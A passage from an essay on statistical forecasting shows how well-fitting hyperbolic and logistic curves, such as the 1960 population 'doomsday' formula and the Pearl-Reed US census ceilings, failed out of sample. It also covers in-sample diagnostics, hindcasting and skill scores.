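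Growth had changed much earlier. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the forecast appeared. Korotayev and Markov place the departure from hyperbolic growth in the early 1970s. These dates are compatible with MacEachern's date of 1993 because they refer to the growth rate, while MacEachern's refers to the population level. Under the formula, annual growth should have risen from about 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1994. Actual growth slowed instead, but population had been somewhat above the curve, so the curve didn't catch up until the 1990s. The forecast of the level therefore looked accurate for some 20 years after the pattern behind it had ended.

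World population was 8.3 billion in July 2026, according to Shorouk News' *بمناسبة اليوم العالمي للسكان.. 8.3 مليار نسمة عدد سكان العالم في يوليو* (2026). The 1960 formula gives about 500 billion for that month. That comparison is harsh, because so close to t₀, a small error in t₀ changes the result enormously. But even with t₀ moved to 2032, the late end of its stated error, and the other two constants unchanged, the formula gives about 31 billion, nearly four times the reported population.

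In the paper's defense, its subtitle makes the date of infinite population conditional on growth continuing "as it has grown in the last two millenia" [sic]. Korotayev and Markov take the real implication to be that the old pattern was about to end, as it then did. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed holding population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was then. This defense is fair, but it also means that the fit gave no information about when or how growth would slow.

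### Other hyperbolas that expired

Population is the best-known case, but Korotayev and Markov fit hyperbolas to several other historical series, mostly with R-squared values above 0.97. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, Korotayev reports that the best-fitting curve for world economic output in the years 1 to 1973 becomes infinite on 23 July 2005. For some of the series, Korotayev and Markov also give the R-squared of an exponential fit.

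| Quantity | Data up to | R-squared, hyperbola | R-squared, exponential | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people in cities above 250,000 | 1960 | 0.974 | 0.492 | 1990 |
| Number of people in those cities | 1960 | 0.996 | 0.637 | 2008 |
| World economic output | 1973 | 0.9986 | not given | 2005 |
| Size of the largest settlement | 1950 | 0.984 | 0.747 | 2040 |

The hyperbola fit much better wherever the table allows a comparison. The three dates of infinity that have passed were still wrong, and with the published constants, the curve for the share of people in large cities passes 100% in 1986, before its date of infinity.

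Korotayev and Markov use the fits to support an explanation of the past, and don't present these dates as forecasts. In their explanation, more people produce more inventions, which support more people. This may well be right for the centuries before 1970. A causal mechanism usually gives better grounds for extrapolation than a fitted curve alone, but this one left out people choosing to have fewer children, which is what happened next. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for that choice.

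Hyperbolas that reach infinity at different dates can fit the data reasonably well. *End of the world in 2026?* offers an interactive version of the 1960 model and points out that a date around 2100, with k raised to 1.17, also gives "a reasonably nice fit". Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes a 2001 analysis by Johansen and Sornette that tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, with corresponding exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The later two dates gave decent fits to the data up to 2000.

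In Yakovenko's own fit, growth is hyperbolic only from about 1700, with population becoming infinite in 2030, and the actual population departs from this curve after 2000. To account for the slowdown, Yakovenko replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a decline. The new curve is close to the data from 1700 to 2023, but the July 2026 population of 8.3 billion is already above the predicted peak. The excess is small, and the fit uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures. The larger disagreement is about timing, since the UN's 2024 projections put the peak in the mid-2080s, more than 50 years later than Yakovenko does.

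### What better in-sample tools can detect

R-squared is a crude tool, and statisticians have better ones that use the same data.

The simplest check is a plot of the residuals against time. R-squared depends only on the sum of the squared residuals, so it ignores their signs and order. In the six-year example, the residuals start positive, turn negative in the middle and end positive, which indicates accelerating growth. Slowing growth produces the reverse pattern, as in Barclay's square-root example. The plot distinguishes the doubled growth rate from the halved one, which R-squared can't do. It also shows whether the line is too high or too low at the last date, where the forecast begins.

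A related method is to plot the data on an axis that would make the proposed curve straight, as a log axis does for an exponential. If population N grows hyperbolically, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when N would become infinite. Yakovenko plots 1/N, and the points after 2000 visibly rise away from the line. Von Foerster and colleagues instead plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time remaining until that date. Yakovenko objects that their plot is poorly suited to finding the date, because the analyst has to assume one before drawing it.

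A test for a squared term puts a number on the curvature. The analyst fits

log y = a + b·t + c·t²

and checks whether c is further from zero than noise would explain, usually more than about twice its standard error. A positive c means that growth is accelerating and a negative c that it is slowing. This can reveal a bend that is statistically clear even when R-squared is 0.98 or higher.

To test for a breakpoint, the analyst fits two straight segments that meet at a chosen date and checks whether the residual sum of squares falls by more than chance would produce. If it does, the slope of the second segment estimates the current growth rate, which is usually the rate a forecaster wants. In the noise-free six-year example, the second segment has exactly the correct 3.5-month doubling time.

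Extra coefficients always create a problem, since adding one can never lower R-squared. Two widely used criteria charge for them. For n points and a model with k fitted quantities, counting the noise variance as one,

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Models can also be compared by the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower values are better. With ten points, one more coefficient has to cut the residual sum of squares (RSS) by 18% to improve AIC and by 21% to improve BIC. With 100 points, cuts of 2% and 4.5% are enough. Comparing models by AIC or BIC can therefore rule out a needlessly complicated curve, which comparing them by R-squared never does. As with R-squared, the comparison is valid only if all the models are fitted to the same variable and the same points.

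These tools would have helped with population, at least in hindsight. In 1990 the population level still agreed well with the 1960 curve, but recent growth rates would have shown an analyst that growth had been slowing for two decades, when the hyperbola required it to accelerate.

### Few points and a searched-for breakpoint

Trend data sets are often too small for these tests to work well. Suppose the six-year series, in which the growth rate doubles, also has random scatter of a factor of two. The test for a squared term detects the acceleration about 95% of the time with 25 quarterly points, but only about 40% of the time with seven yearly points. Failing to find curvature in a short series is therefore weak evidence that the growth is exponential.

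Residual plots have the same problem. A bend typically makes the residuals change sign twice. If each sign were an independent coin toss, two or fewer changes would occur about a third of the time with seven points, but only about once in 56,000 times with 25.

Searching for the breakpoint causes the opposite error, finding a change that isn't there. The usual 5% false-alarm rate applies when the analyst has chosen the date in advance, for instance because a new manufacturing process began that year. Analysts more often try many dates and report the one that fits best. Even if nothing had changed, 20 independent tests at 5% each would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests of neighboring dates share most of their data, so the actual rate is lower, but it's still well above 5%. Statisticians have worked out stricter thresholds for breakpoints found by searching, and an analyst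 who uses the ordinary threshold will report too many.

Software that counts only the new slope as an extra coefficient has the same fault, because the date of the break is also fitted. If both are counted, the residual sum of squares for ten points has to fall by 33% to improve AIC. AIC penalizes extra parameters too little in small samples, and the standard correction for this raises the required fall to 78%.

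All of these tests also assume independent deviations, so the random walks described earlier can pass for series with real bends and kinks.

### The best description of the past

Even when an analyst has plenty of data and uses every tool correctly, the forecast can depend on the choice of curve, because two curves that fit the sample almost equally well may be far apart later.

The six-year example, which has no noise, shows this. Adding a squared term raises R-squared from 0.973 to 0.998, removing 94% of the residual sum of squares. AIC and BIC would both be much lower for the new curve than for the straight line. But the new curve's forecast two years ahead is too high by a factor of 7.4, hardly better than the straight line's, which was too low by a factor of eight. The squared term makes growth accelerate forever, but actual growth sped up once and then held steady.

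Without noise, the correct model, which has a breakpoint, gets an R-squared of exactly 1 here and is easy to distinguish from the curve with the squared term. With scatter of a factor of two, using the squared term instead of the breakpoint adds only about 3% to the residual variance. The breakpoint model would then need roughly a hundred data points to get the better BIC on average. Few technology trends have that many, and comparisons of this kind on METR's data use far fewer.

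AIC and BIC also don't measure how well a curve forecasts beyond the data. AIC estimates how well a model would predict new observations from the same process at dates like those already in the sample. BIC is designed to find the most probable model among the candidates. Neither penalizes a curve for behaving wildly outside the sample, and both can rank only the curves included in the comparison.

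A term in a growth equation that is negligible throughout the record can still dominate afterward, and no criterion can reliably detect it from data in which it had almost no effect. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) describe 12,000 years of population growth with a single nonlinear equation. By neglecting higher-order terms, they obtain exponential growth, logistic growth and the 1960 hyperbola as limits of that equation.

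In-sample tools are still useful because they can rule out a forecast that the data already contradict. A bend in the residuals shows that the long-run line starts from the wrong level and probably has the wrong slope. Refitting to the most recent data reduces that bias but leaves fewer points, so the new slope is less certain. In the example where growth sped up only in the sixth year, quarterly data provide five points for estimating the new rate.

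With the 24 population estimates available in 1960, a careful analyst using all these tools would have rejected the exponential and probably kept the hyperbola. That was the right choice for the period up to 1958. The slowdown began in the following decade, so no test could have detected it in those data.

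## Why early data cannot show where a logistic curve levels off

The hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population had no slowdown in it. A forecaster who expects growth to slow can use a logistic curve instead, which has a ceiling built in. The curve is the solution of the equation

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y' is the speed at which y increases, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling (r and K in the first section's formula). While y is far below L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the equation is almost y' = ky, which describes exponential growth.

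The proportional growth rate is k(1 − y/L), so it is 99% of k when y is at 1% of the ceiling, 90% when y is at 10%, and 50% at the inflection point. An exponential with the same starting value and k is only 1% higher than the logistic when the logistic is at 1% of its ceiling, 11% higher at 10%, and twice as high at the inflection point.

### A straight line through an S-curve

Suppose a quantity starts at one millionth of its ceiling, doubles every year at first and follows a logistic curve exactly. It reaches the inflection point after 19.9 years. A log-linear fit to those years has an R-squared of 0.9993, but if the fitted line is extended by half the record's length, it reaches about 700 times the ceiling.

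The table shows what happens if the record stops earlier or later.

| Record stops at | Length of record | R-squared of log-linear fit | Line ÷ actual value at last date | Line ÷ actual value ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of ceiling | 13.3 years | 0.9999997 | 1.01 | 11 |
| 10% of ceiling | 16.8 years | 0.99998 | 1.08 | 110 |
| 50% of ceiling | 19.9 years | 0.9993 | 1.6 | 700 |
| 99% of ceiling | 26.6 years | 0.97 | 11 | 3,400 |

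R-squared is highest in the first row, where the data contain almost no sign of a ceiling. In the last row, growth has slowed to 1% of its initial rate, but the fitted line still rises at 83% of that rate and R-squared is 0.97.

A plot of the residuals would show the bend in the last two rows, because these data have no noise. In real data, noise makes the bend harder to see. Up to the inflection point, the curve typically differs from the line by only about 11%, and random scatter of a factor of two would hide that difference completely in 20 yearly points.

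### The effect of a one percent error

The obvious remedy is to fit a logistic curve instead of a line. With perfect data this works, since a logistic curve has three constants and three exact readings determine them. The reciprocal of y is 1/L plus a term that shrinks exponentially, so if u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the reciprocals of three evenly spaced readings,

L = (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂) / (u₁u₃ − u₂²)

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 can produce yearly readings of 9.90, 19.61 and 38.46. The formula returns 1,000 from these readings if we keep enough decimals. If the middle reading is 1% too high, at 19.80, the estimated ceiling falls to 341. If it is 1% too low, at 19.41, the formula gives a negative number, which means growth appears to be accelerating, with no ceiling.

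The ceiling is so sensitive because the formula calculates it from the slight fall in the growth rate between the first year and the second, which is about 1% here. More readings average out some of the noise, but slowly. Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, generated noisy points from a known S-curve and refitted the curve as each point arrived. The fit was still wrong with more than 40 points, well into the middle stretch where growth is roughly linear. It recovered the right curve only once the data began to level off. Crozier calls this test idealistic because real data rarely follow any S-curve so closely.

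### Growth and damping

So far the analyst has known that the curve is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, drop that assumption. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong of the earlier sections.) They write S-shaped growth in general as

y' = k·H(y)·y

where H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic equation, H is 1 − y/L. Early data reveal k, because growth then depends on almost nothing else. The ceiling depends on where H reaches zero, and early data come from the range where H is still close to 1.

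A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its constants, and unidentifiable if different constants would produce the same data. Sandberg and colleagues give an example of the second kind, with the damping term

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

A quantity could grow exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then follow a logistic equation with twice the original growth rate. If it now stands at 100 and is still growing exponentially, its ceiling could be 300 or 300 million, and even infinitely many noise-free observations up to now would not distinguish the two. A log-linear fit to those observations would have an R-squared of exactly 1 in either case. After reaching half its ceiling, the quantity would get to 99% of it in the time that 3.3 doublings used to take.

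That damping term is crude, but it represents a common situation. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an earlier essay version of the argument, gives the example of people adopting a new technology. The early data come entirely from enthusiasts, while the ceiling depends on how many reluctant people eventually adopt it. If the two groups behave differently, the early data contain no information about the ceiling.

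Sandberg and colleagues also simulated a contagion spreading from person to person and fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases at successive dates. Until the real inflection point, around time 20, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast, so an analyst would have predicted at each date that it was about to come. Early estimates of the ceiling therefore tend toward twice the current level, because a logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling.

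In a second simulation, Sandberg and colleagues divided the population into groups of 10% and 90% and ran two versions with different levels of immunity and incubation periods. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged strongly. The researchers say that forecasts made from the first 18 days would, and should, have been identical in the two versions.

Recent work on epidemics can seem to contradict this. In *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) proved that perfect data on new cases would determine the constants of six growth models, several of them generalizations of the logistic, although for one model the starting conditions must also be known. They then added random errors to mpox, COVID-19 and Ebola data, refitted the models a thousand times at each noise level, and concluded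 that the constants are identifiable in practice too.

The first result assumes that the chosen model is correct, so it does not rule out a different damping term. The second used mpox data that run past the epidemic's peak, when damping is already visible. The fits do show how much these later data help, since three different models estimated the epidemic's final size at 29,000, 29,000 and 31,000 cases. But one model's confidence interval of 28,998 to 29,002 cases is hard to believe, because the stated 20% errors in the weekly counts should produce an uncertainty of several percent.

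### Other S-curves fit as well

Pierre-François Verhulst, the Belgian mathematician who named the logistic curve, wrote in 1845 that one could make infinitely many hypotheses about how population growth slows. For the curve's damping term, he chose the simplest, a growth rate that falls in proportion to the increase in population. Shulman (1997) translates the passage in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*.

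A good fit does little to justify choosing the logistic over other S-shaped curves. Feller (1940), in *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology*, took data that biologists had offered as confirmation of the logistic law and showed that other S-shaped curves fitted them as well. Uchmański (2026), in *Why I don't like logistic equation*, cites Feller for the stronger claim that the logistic fits the data poorly. Even if the logistic fits well, the fit is not evidence for it over other curves that fit equally well. Wolfram's *Comparison of Six Sigmoid Growth Curve Models* lets users generate data from one of six S-curves and fit any of the others, and describes most of them as interchangeable by statistical criteria.

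Curves that fit the same data equally well can level off at very different heights if the data stop early, but they must level off at about the same height if the data already reach the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues drew four S-curves that are identical up to the inflection point and differ only in how sharply damping increases afterward. The highest levels off at twice its value at the inflection point and the lowest at about 1.3 times.

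In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) tested whether fit can identify the right curve. They sorted 29 models from the literature into three classes by when the inflection point occurs, then simulated data from known processes so they knew the right answer. Using fit and stability, they found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than the best one, and concluded that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". They therefore averaged the forecasts of several models, which tended to do better than the individual models.

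### A ceiling for the United States

The most famous logistic forecast is of the United States population. In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University published a logistic curve based on the censuses from 1790 to 1910, with a ceiling of 197.27 million. The curve misses the 13 counts by less than half a million people on average, for an R-squared of 0.9997 on the original scale.

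Pearl and Reed wrote in their 1920 paper that fitting a curve to raw data cannot in itself demonstrate the law behind the growth. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Pearl Verhulst logistic process*, close fits such as this one led others to wrongly treat the logistic as a universal law.

The forecasts were accurate at first. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) compared them with the next three censuses. The forecast was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. They could not tell whether the 1940 error was a fluctuation or the start of a new trend, so they fitted a second curve to all 16 censuses. The second curve had a lower ceiling, 184 million.

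| Year | 1920 curve (millions) | 1940 curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The census figures here come from *U.S. Population Data*. From 1950 they include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%. The population had passed both ceilings by 1970. By 2000, it was 52% above the first forecast and 61% above the second.

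The second curve fitted the 16 censuses better than the first, with a root-mean-square deviation of 0.88 million instead of 1.37 million, but its forecasts were worse in every year of the table. Pearl and colleagues had lowered the ceiling just before the postwar baby boom because an earlier forecast was slightly too high.

They had already limited the theory to periods without serious changes in the conditions of growth, and wrote that one should derive a new curve after such a change. This is reasonable as a description of population growth but weak as a basis for forecasting, because they offered no way to recognize such a change other than seeing the counts depart from the curve.

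The original curve also matches the pattern in the contagion simulation. It put the inflection point in 1914, four years after the last census it used, and its ceiling was 2.1 times that census count. The curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, and the three-reading formula gives the same ceiling from those counts. Applying the formula to the first, middle and last census available at other dates therefore gives the ceiling an analyst would have calculated then.

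| Last census used | Population then (millions) | Estimated ceiling (millions) | Ceiling ÷ population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 12.9 | 80 | 6.2 |
| 1850 | 23.2 | 431 | 19 |
| 1870 | 38.6 | 223 | 5.8 |
| 1890 | 62.9 | 251 | 4.0 |
| 1910 | 92.0 | 197 | 2.1 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 188 | 1.5 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 207 | 1.4 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 257 | 1.3 |
| 1990 | 249.6 | 296 | 1.2 |

The estimated ceiling never stabilizes, and the population has since passed every ceiling in the table except the 1850 one. The 1870 estimate also depends on which count we use for that year. The 38.6 million given by Pearl and colleagues produces a ceiling of 223 million, while the 39.8 million in *U.S. Population Data* produces one of 354 million. Least squares would use all the censuses and be less sensitive to any single one, but it has not produced a stable ceiling either. The fit in *U.S. Population Data* for 1790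 to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million, more than twice the 1920 estimate.

Pearl made a similar forecast for the world, which Time reported in *Flattened Population* when world population was about 2.1 billion. He expected his logistic curve to level off at 2.6 billion about 160 years later. World population passed 2.6 billion in the early 1950s and is now more than three times that.

### Peak oil and the pandemic

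Forecasts of oil production often assume that the total oil extracted so far follows a logistic curve. Yearly production then follows a bell-shaped curve, which peaks when the total reaches its inflection point. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000.

US oil output peaked in 1970 and then declined for decades, which made Hubbert's method famous. But he had taken the total amount of recoverable oil from outside estimates, so the forecast's success is little evidence that the ceiling can be estimated from production data. Shale drilling later increased the amount of recoverable oil, and US output passed its 1970 record in 2018.

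The world forecast failed, as oil production kept rising after 2000. Sandberg and colleagues describe repeated later predictions of an imminent peak that were also wrong. Not all of them came from fitted curves, but their failure is still discouraging because data on oil are plentiful and nobody disputes that the amount in the ground is finite.

Sandberg and colleagues describe a data scientist whose S-curve fitted US COVID-19 cases excellently in April 2020 and then stopped fitting. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021, there had been more than ten times that many cases. Later waves and policy changes account for part of the error, but a curve fitted to the first wave could not have included them.

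Modis (2007), a strong advocate of logistic forecasting, reports having made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, he admits that later data sometimes invalidated an excellent fit and its forecast. This puzzles him because he expects well-established logistic growth to reflect a natural law. Poor identifiability is a simpler explanation, at least where the data stopped early, because many other curves would have fitted just as well and the quantity followed one of them.

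### "Every exponential ends"

Exponential growth surely can't last forever in physical quantities, and often can't in others. People who distrust a straight line on a log axis often point this out, but it doesn't show when growth will slow. In the noise-free example, it was as true in year 5 as in year 20, and anyone who concluded from it in year 5 that growth was nearly over would have missed a further 30,000-fold increase.

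A logistic curve fitted to early data can be wrong in either direction. The curve through the US censuses of 1790, 1810 and 1830 gives a population of 70 million for 1940. The curve through those of 1790, 1820 and 1850 gives 201 million. The actual count was 131 million, so the first forecast was 47% too low and the second 53% too high, although their last data points are only 20 years apart. Sigmoids fitted to the time horizons of AI models have the same problem, which a later section covers.

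Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound if damping is likely to strengthen at least in proportion to y, and as an upper bound if damping is likely to set in quickly while y is still small. Choosing between these requires some knowledge of the process, which the fit does not provide.

Early data can rule out a single logistic curve if the percentage growth rate is rising steadily, apart from temporary disturbances. The British statistician Udny Yule pointed out in a 1925 address, quoted by Shulman, that the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls continuously from the start. A quantity whose rate is steadily rising may be passing from one cycle of growth to a faster one, as when an agricultural country develops industry.

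### When logistic forecasts work

A logistic forecast is far more useful when the forecaster knows the ceiling, L, from another source. For example, a market share cannot exceed 100%, and the number of people a disease infects cannot exceed the population. If L is known and growth is logistic, the ratio y/(L − y) grows exactly exponentially, so its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line that crosses zero at the inflection point.

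Forecasting the inflection point does not require a precise estimate of the ceiling, L. While y is small, overestimating L by a factor of two delays the forecast inflection point by only one doubling time. The exact form of damping can have an equally small effect. With Sandberg and colleagues' piecewise damping term, a quantity that starts at a millionth of its ceiling reaches the inflection point one doubling time earlier than it does with the logistic. Errors in the growth rate matter more over a long extrapolation because they accumulate. If the estimated doubling time is 5% too long, the forecast is a year late after 20 yearly doublings.

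An upper limit is often well above the actual ceiling. The number of smartphone owners can't exceed the population, for example, but some people will never buy one. For a disease that spreads through a uniform, randomly mixing population, Sandberg and colleagues give the ceiling as P(1 − 1/R₀), where P is the population and R₀ is the number of people each infected person infects. The ceiling is a third of the population if R₀ is 1.5 and two thirds if it is 3. Early in an outbreak of a new disease, estimates of R₀ are very uncertain, so estimates of the ceiling are too.

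Knowing the growth rate independently may help too. In another of Sandberg and colleagues' simulations, the true ceiling was 1 and the data were five noisy points from before the inflection point. Over 500 runs, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they began by assuming that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, so they could have got the right answer without using the data.

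The other favorable case is a record that extends past the inflection point, as the mpox data do, because it includes the slowdown. But such a record is not always enough. By 1940 the US censuses extended 26 years past the inflection point of the 1920 curve, and population growth then picked up again.

Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, reviewed the evidence on S-curves for the spread of new products and were less pessimistic than Sandberg and colleagues. They found that simple models tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that a fixed ceiling estimated from the data is hard to beat. These findings only compare methods with each other, so all the methods could still have large errors. Meade and Islam also recommend judging a model by its short-term forecasts, which a forecaster can check before relying on the ceiling.

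## How hindcasting measures forecast error

Hindcasting tests a trend line without waiting for new data, by withholding recent data and scoring forecasts against them. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They chose the method because it directly tests predictive power instead of goodness of fit, and because it mimics the steps of a real forecast.

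### The procedure

For a log-linear trend, the steps are:

1. Choose a forecast origin, the last date whose data the fit may use.
2. Hide all later data.
3. Fit a line to the logarithms of the remaining data.
4. Extend the line to several later dates, such as one, two and four years ahead.
5. Subtract each forecast from the actual logarithm and record the difference, the log error.
6. Move the origin forward and repeat until the data run out.
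7. Average the size of the errors separately for each distance ahead.

An error on a log scale corresponds to a multiplicative error in the original quantity. On a base-10 axis, an error of 0.6 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of about four. On an axis where each unit is a doubling, an error of three means it was wrong by a factor of eight.

Testing forecasts from a single origin is rarely enough to measure their error. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) explains that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor method beat a better one at a single origin. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) notes that a single origin provides only one forecast for each distance. It also warns against mixing distances, since the best method for one step ahead may be a bad one for 400 steps ahead.

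The analyst also has to choose how much history to use in each fit. An expanding window uses all the data up to the forecast origin, which suits short series. A rolling window uses only a fixed number of recent years, which helps if the growth rate has changed. Farmer and Lafond mostly used a six-year rolling window so that they could make many forecasts from short series.

Hewamalage and colleagues describe how an analyst can accidentally leak later data into the earlier part of a series by smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it. For example, a centered five-year moving average at the forecast origin includes data from the following two years.

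### A worked example

Suppose a quantity doubles twice a year from year 0 to year 4 and four times a year from year 4 to year 8. A log-linear fit to the nine annual values has an R-squared of 0.97.

The table shows hindcasts from four origin years, each using all the data up to that year. The errors are measured in doublings, and every forecast was too low.

| Forecast origin | R-squared up to the origin | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead | Four years ahead |
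|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Year 5 | 0.98 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 6.1 | |
| Year 6 | 0.97 | 2.9 | 4.3 | | |
| Year 7 | 0.97 | 2.9 | | | |
| Average error | | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Average as a factor | | 6 | 19 | 66 | 256 |

With a forecast origin of year 4, the fit has an R-squared of 1, but its forecast for year 8 is too low by a factor of 256 (8 doublings). With an origin of year 6, R-squared is 0.97 and the forecast for year 8 is too low by a factor of about 20. The forecast improves as the origin moves forward, even though R-squared falls slightly.

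No analyst in year 4 could have predicted the coming change from these data by any method, including a hindcast. But by year 8, a hindcast would show that lines fitted to this series have missed by a factor of six after one year and by far more after four, errors that the R-squared of 0.97 does not measure.

### Skill and the choice of baseline

A factor error of 20 may be terrible or respectable, depending on how hard the quantity is to forecast. Forecasters therefore compare a method with a simple alternative, the baseline. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, defines a skill score as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, divided by the gain that a perfect forecast would bring. For squared errors this becomes

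skill = 1 − Σ(model error²) / Σ(baseline error²)

A perfect method scores 1, and a method that only matches the baseline scores 0. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores* says that if the score is negative, one might as well use the baseline.

The simplest baseline is "no change", which repeats the last known value and is hard to beat for some series. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that it is the best possible forecast for a random walk with no drift, so any method that beats it there does so by luck.

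For a growing series it is much too easy to beat. From year 6 of the worked example, "no change" forecasts 16 doublings for year 8, which is 8 too few, while the fitted line is 4.3 too few. The line's skill is therefore 1 − 18.4/64, or 0.71, for a forecast that was about 20 times too low. (Including the forecast for year 7 lowers the skill to 0.67.)

A baseline that continues the latest growth rate is harder to beat. From year 6, it adds four doublings a year and predicts year 8 exactly. Over all ten forecasts in the table, the fitted line's skill is 0.73 against "no change" and −0.82 against the latest growth rate. Another baseline starts from the latest value and adds the average growth over the record, as Farmer and Lafond did within their window. From year 6, its forecast for year 8 is about six times too low. The fitted line does worse than this, partly because it starts well below the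 latest value.

The latest growth rate is exact here only because the example has no noise. If growth had been steady, with independent scatter of a factor of two, a rate estimated from two neighboring points would give a typical error of a factor of 13 two years ahead, compared with 2.7 for a line through seven points. It is therefore worth reporting more than one baseline. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) proposes similar standards for weather forecasts sent to farmers, including baselines relevant to the farmers' decisions and no cherry-picking of scores.

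Skill scores are also biased when there are few forecasts. Wheatcroft works out the case of two equally good methods with independent, normally distributed errors. Their expected skill relative to each other should be zero, but over N forecasts it is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −1 for four. The errors themselves don't have this bias, so a small study should report them alongside any skill score.

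### Out-of-sample R-squared

Out-of-sample R-squared is a skill score whose baseline is an average, so it too can be negative. *The out-of-sample R^2* uses the average of the data available for fitting as the baseline prediction for every new case.

For a growth trend, this baseline is even easier to beat than "no change". In the worked example, the first five values average 4 doublings, and the next four are 12, 16, 20 and 24. The forecasts from year 4 are too low by factors of 4 to 256, but their out-of-sample R-squared is 0.86.

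Some analysts use the average of the new outcomes instead, which no forecaster could have known in advance. That average is 18, and R-squared drops to −0.5. Others report the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is 1 here because both rise in a straight line. In sample, all three calculations would give the same number for a least-squares line. *Designing for Prediction* shows that R-squared and squared correlation can differ out of sample, so a reported "out-of-sample R-squared" means little unless its author says how it was calculated.

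Cross-validation can also produce a high R-squared without testing a forecast. The analyst usually removes points at random, fits the model to the rest and predicts the missing ones. Removing each year of the worked example in turn gives an R-squared of 0.96 by the formula in *The out-of-sample R^2*. Seven of the nine removed years have data on both sides, so most of the predictions fill gaps between known years. The formula also assumes that new outcomes have the same expected value as old ones, which is false for anything that grows.

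When different quantities are pooled, their range of values again inflates R-squared. Suppose half of the outcomes lie near 1,000 and half near a billion, with a typical spread of a factor of two within each group. If every forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, R-squared measured against the average outcome is about −10 within each group. For both groups together it is 0.89, because a tenfold error is small compared with the millionfold gap between the groups.

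Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, found the same effect in weather forecasting. They imagined two islands with unpredictable weather, where forecasters can only draw temperatures at random from each island's usual range. These forecasts should have no skill, but they seemed skillful at predicting whether the temperature would be above zero when the islands were pooled for scoring. The apparent skill increased with the difference between the islands' climates. If one island's average is one standard deviation above zero and the other's is one below, the Brier skill score, a common measure, is about 0.46. At two standard deviations, it is about 0.91.

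Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately, then averaging the scores if a single number is necessary. For growth trends, that means calculating skill separately for each series and forecast horizon. Pooled scores also make it harder to choose between methods, because good and mediocre forecasts both score close to 1.

### Why residuals understate forecast error

In the worked example, the line fitted to data up to year 6 has a typical residual of 0.9 doublings, a factor of 1.9. Its forecast for year 8 was off by 4.3 doublings, nearly five times as much. Some gap between residuals and forecast error is normal.

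Errors are larger on fresh data than on the fitted data partly because least squares chooses the line that makes the residuals on the fitted data as small as possible. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, show the size of this effect for a model with k coefficients and independent noise. On average, the fitted model's sum of squared errors is smaller than the true model's by k times the noise variance on the fitted data, and larger by the same amount on fresh data. A line has two coefficients, so its sum of squared errors is larger on fresh data by an average of four times the noise variance.

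That calculation assumes the new data come from the same dates as the old, and extrapolating beyond those dates adds error. For a line fitted to seven yearly points, the typical error two years ahead is 1.7 times the typical residual by the standard formula. The ratio is much higher in the example, at nearly five, where the line has the wrong shape.

Shocks that last widen the gap further, as in the random-step series described earlier. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift, which adds a random shock, n, to the growth rate, μ, each year:

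yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

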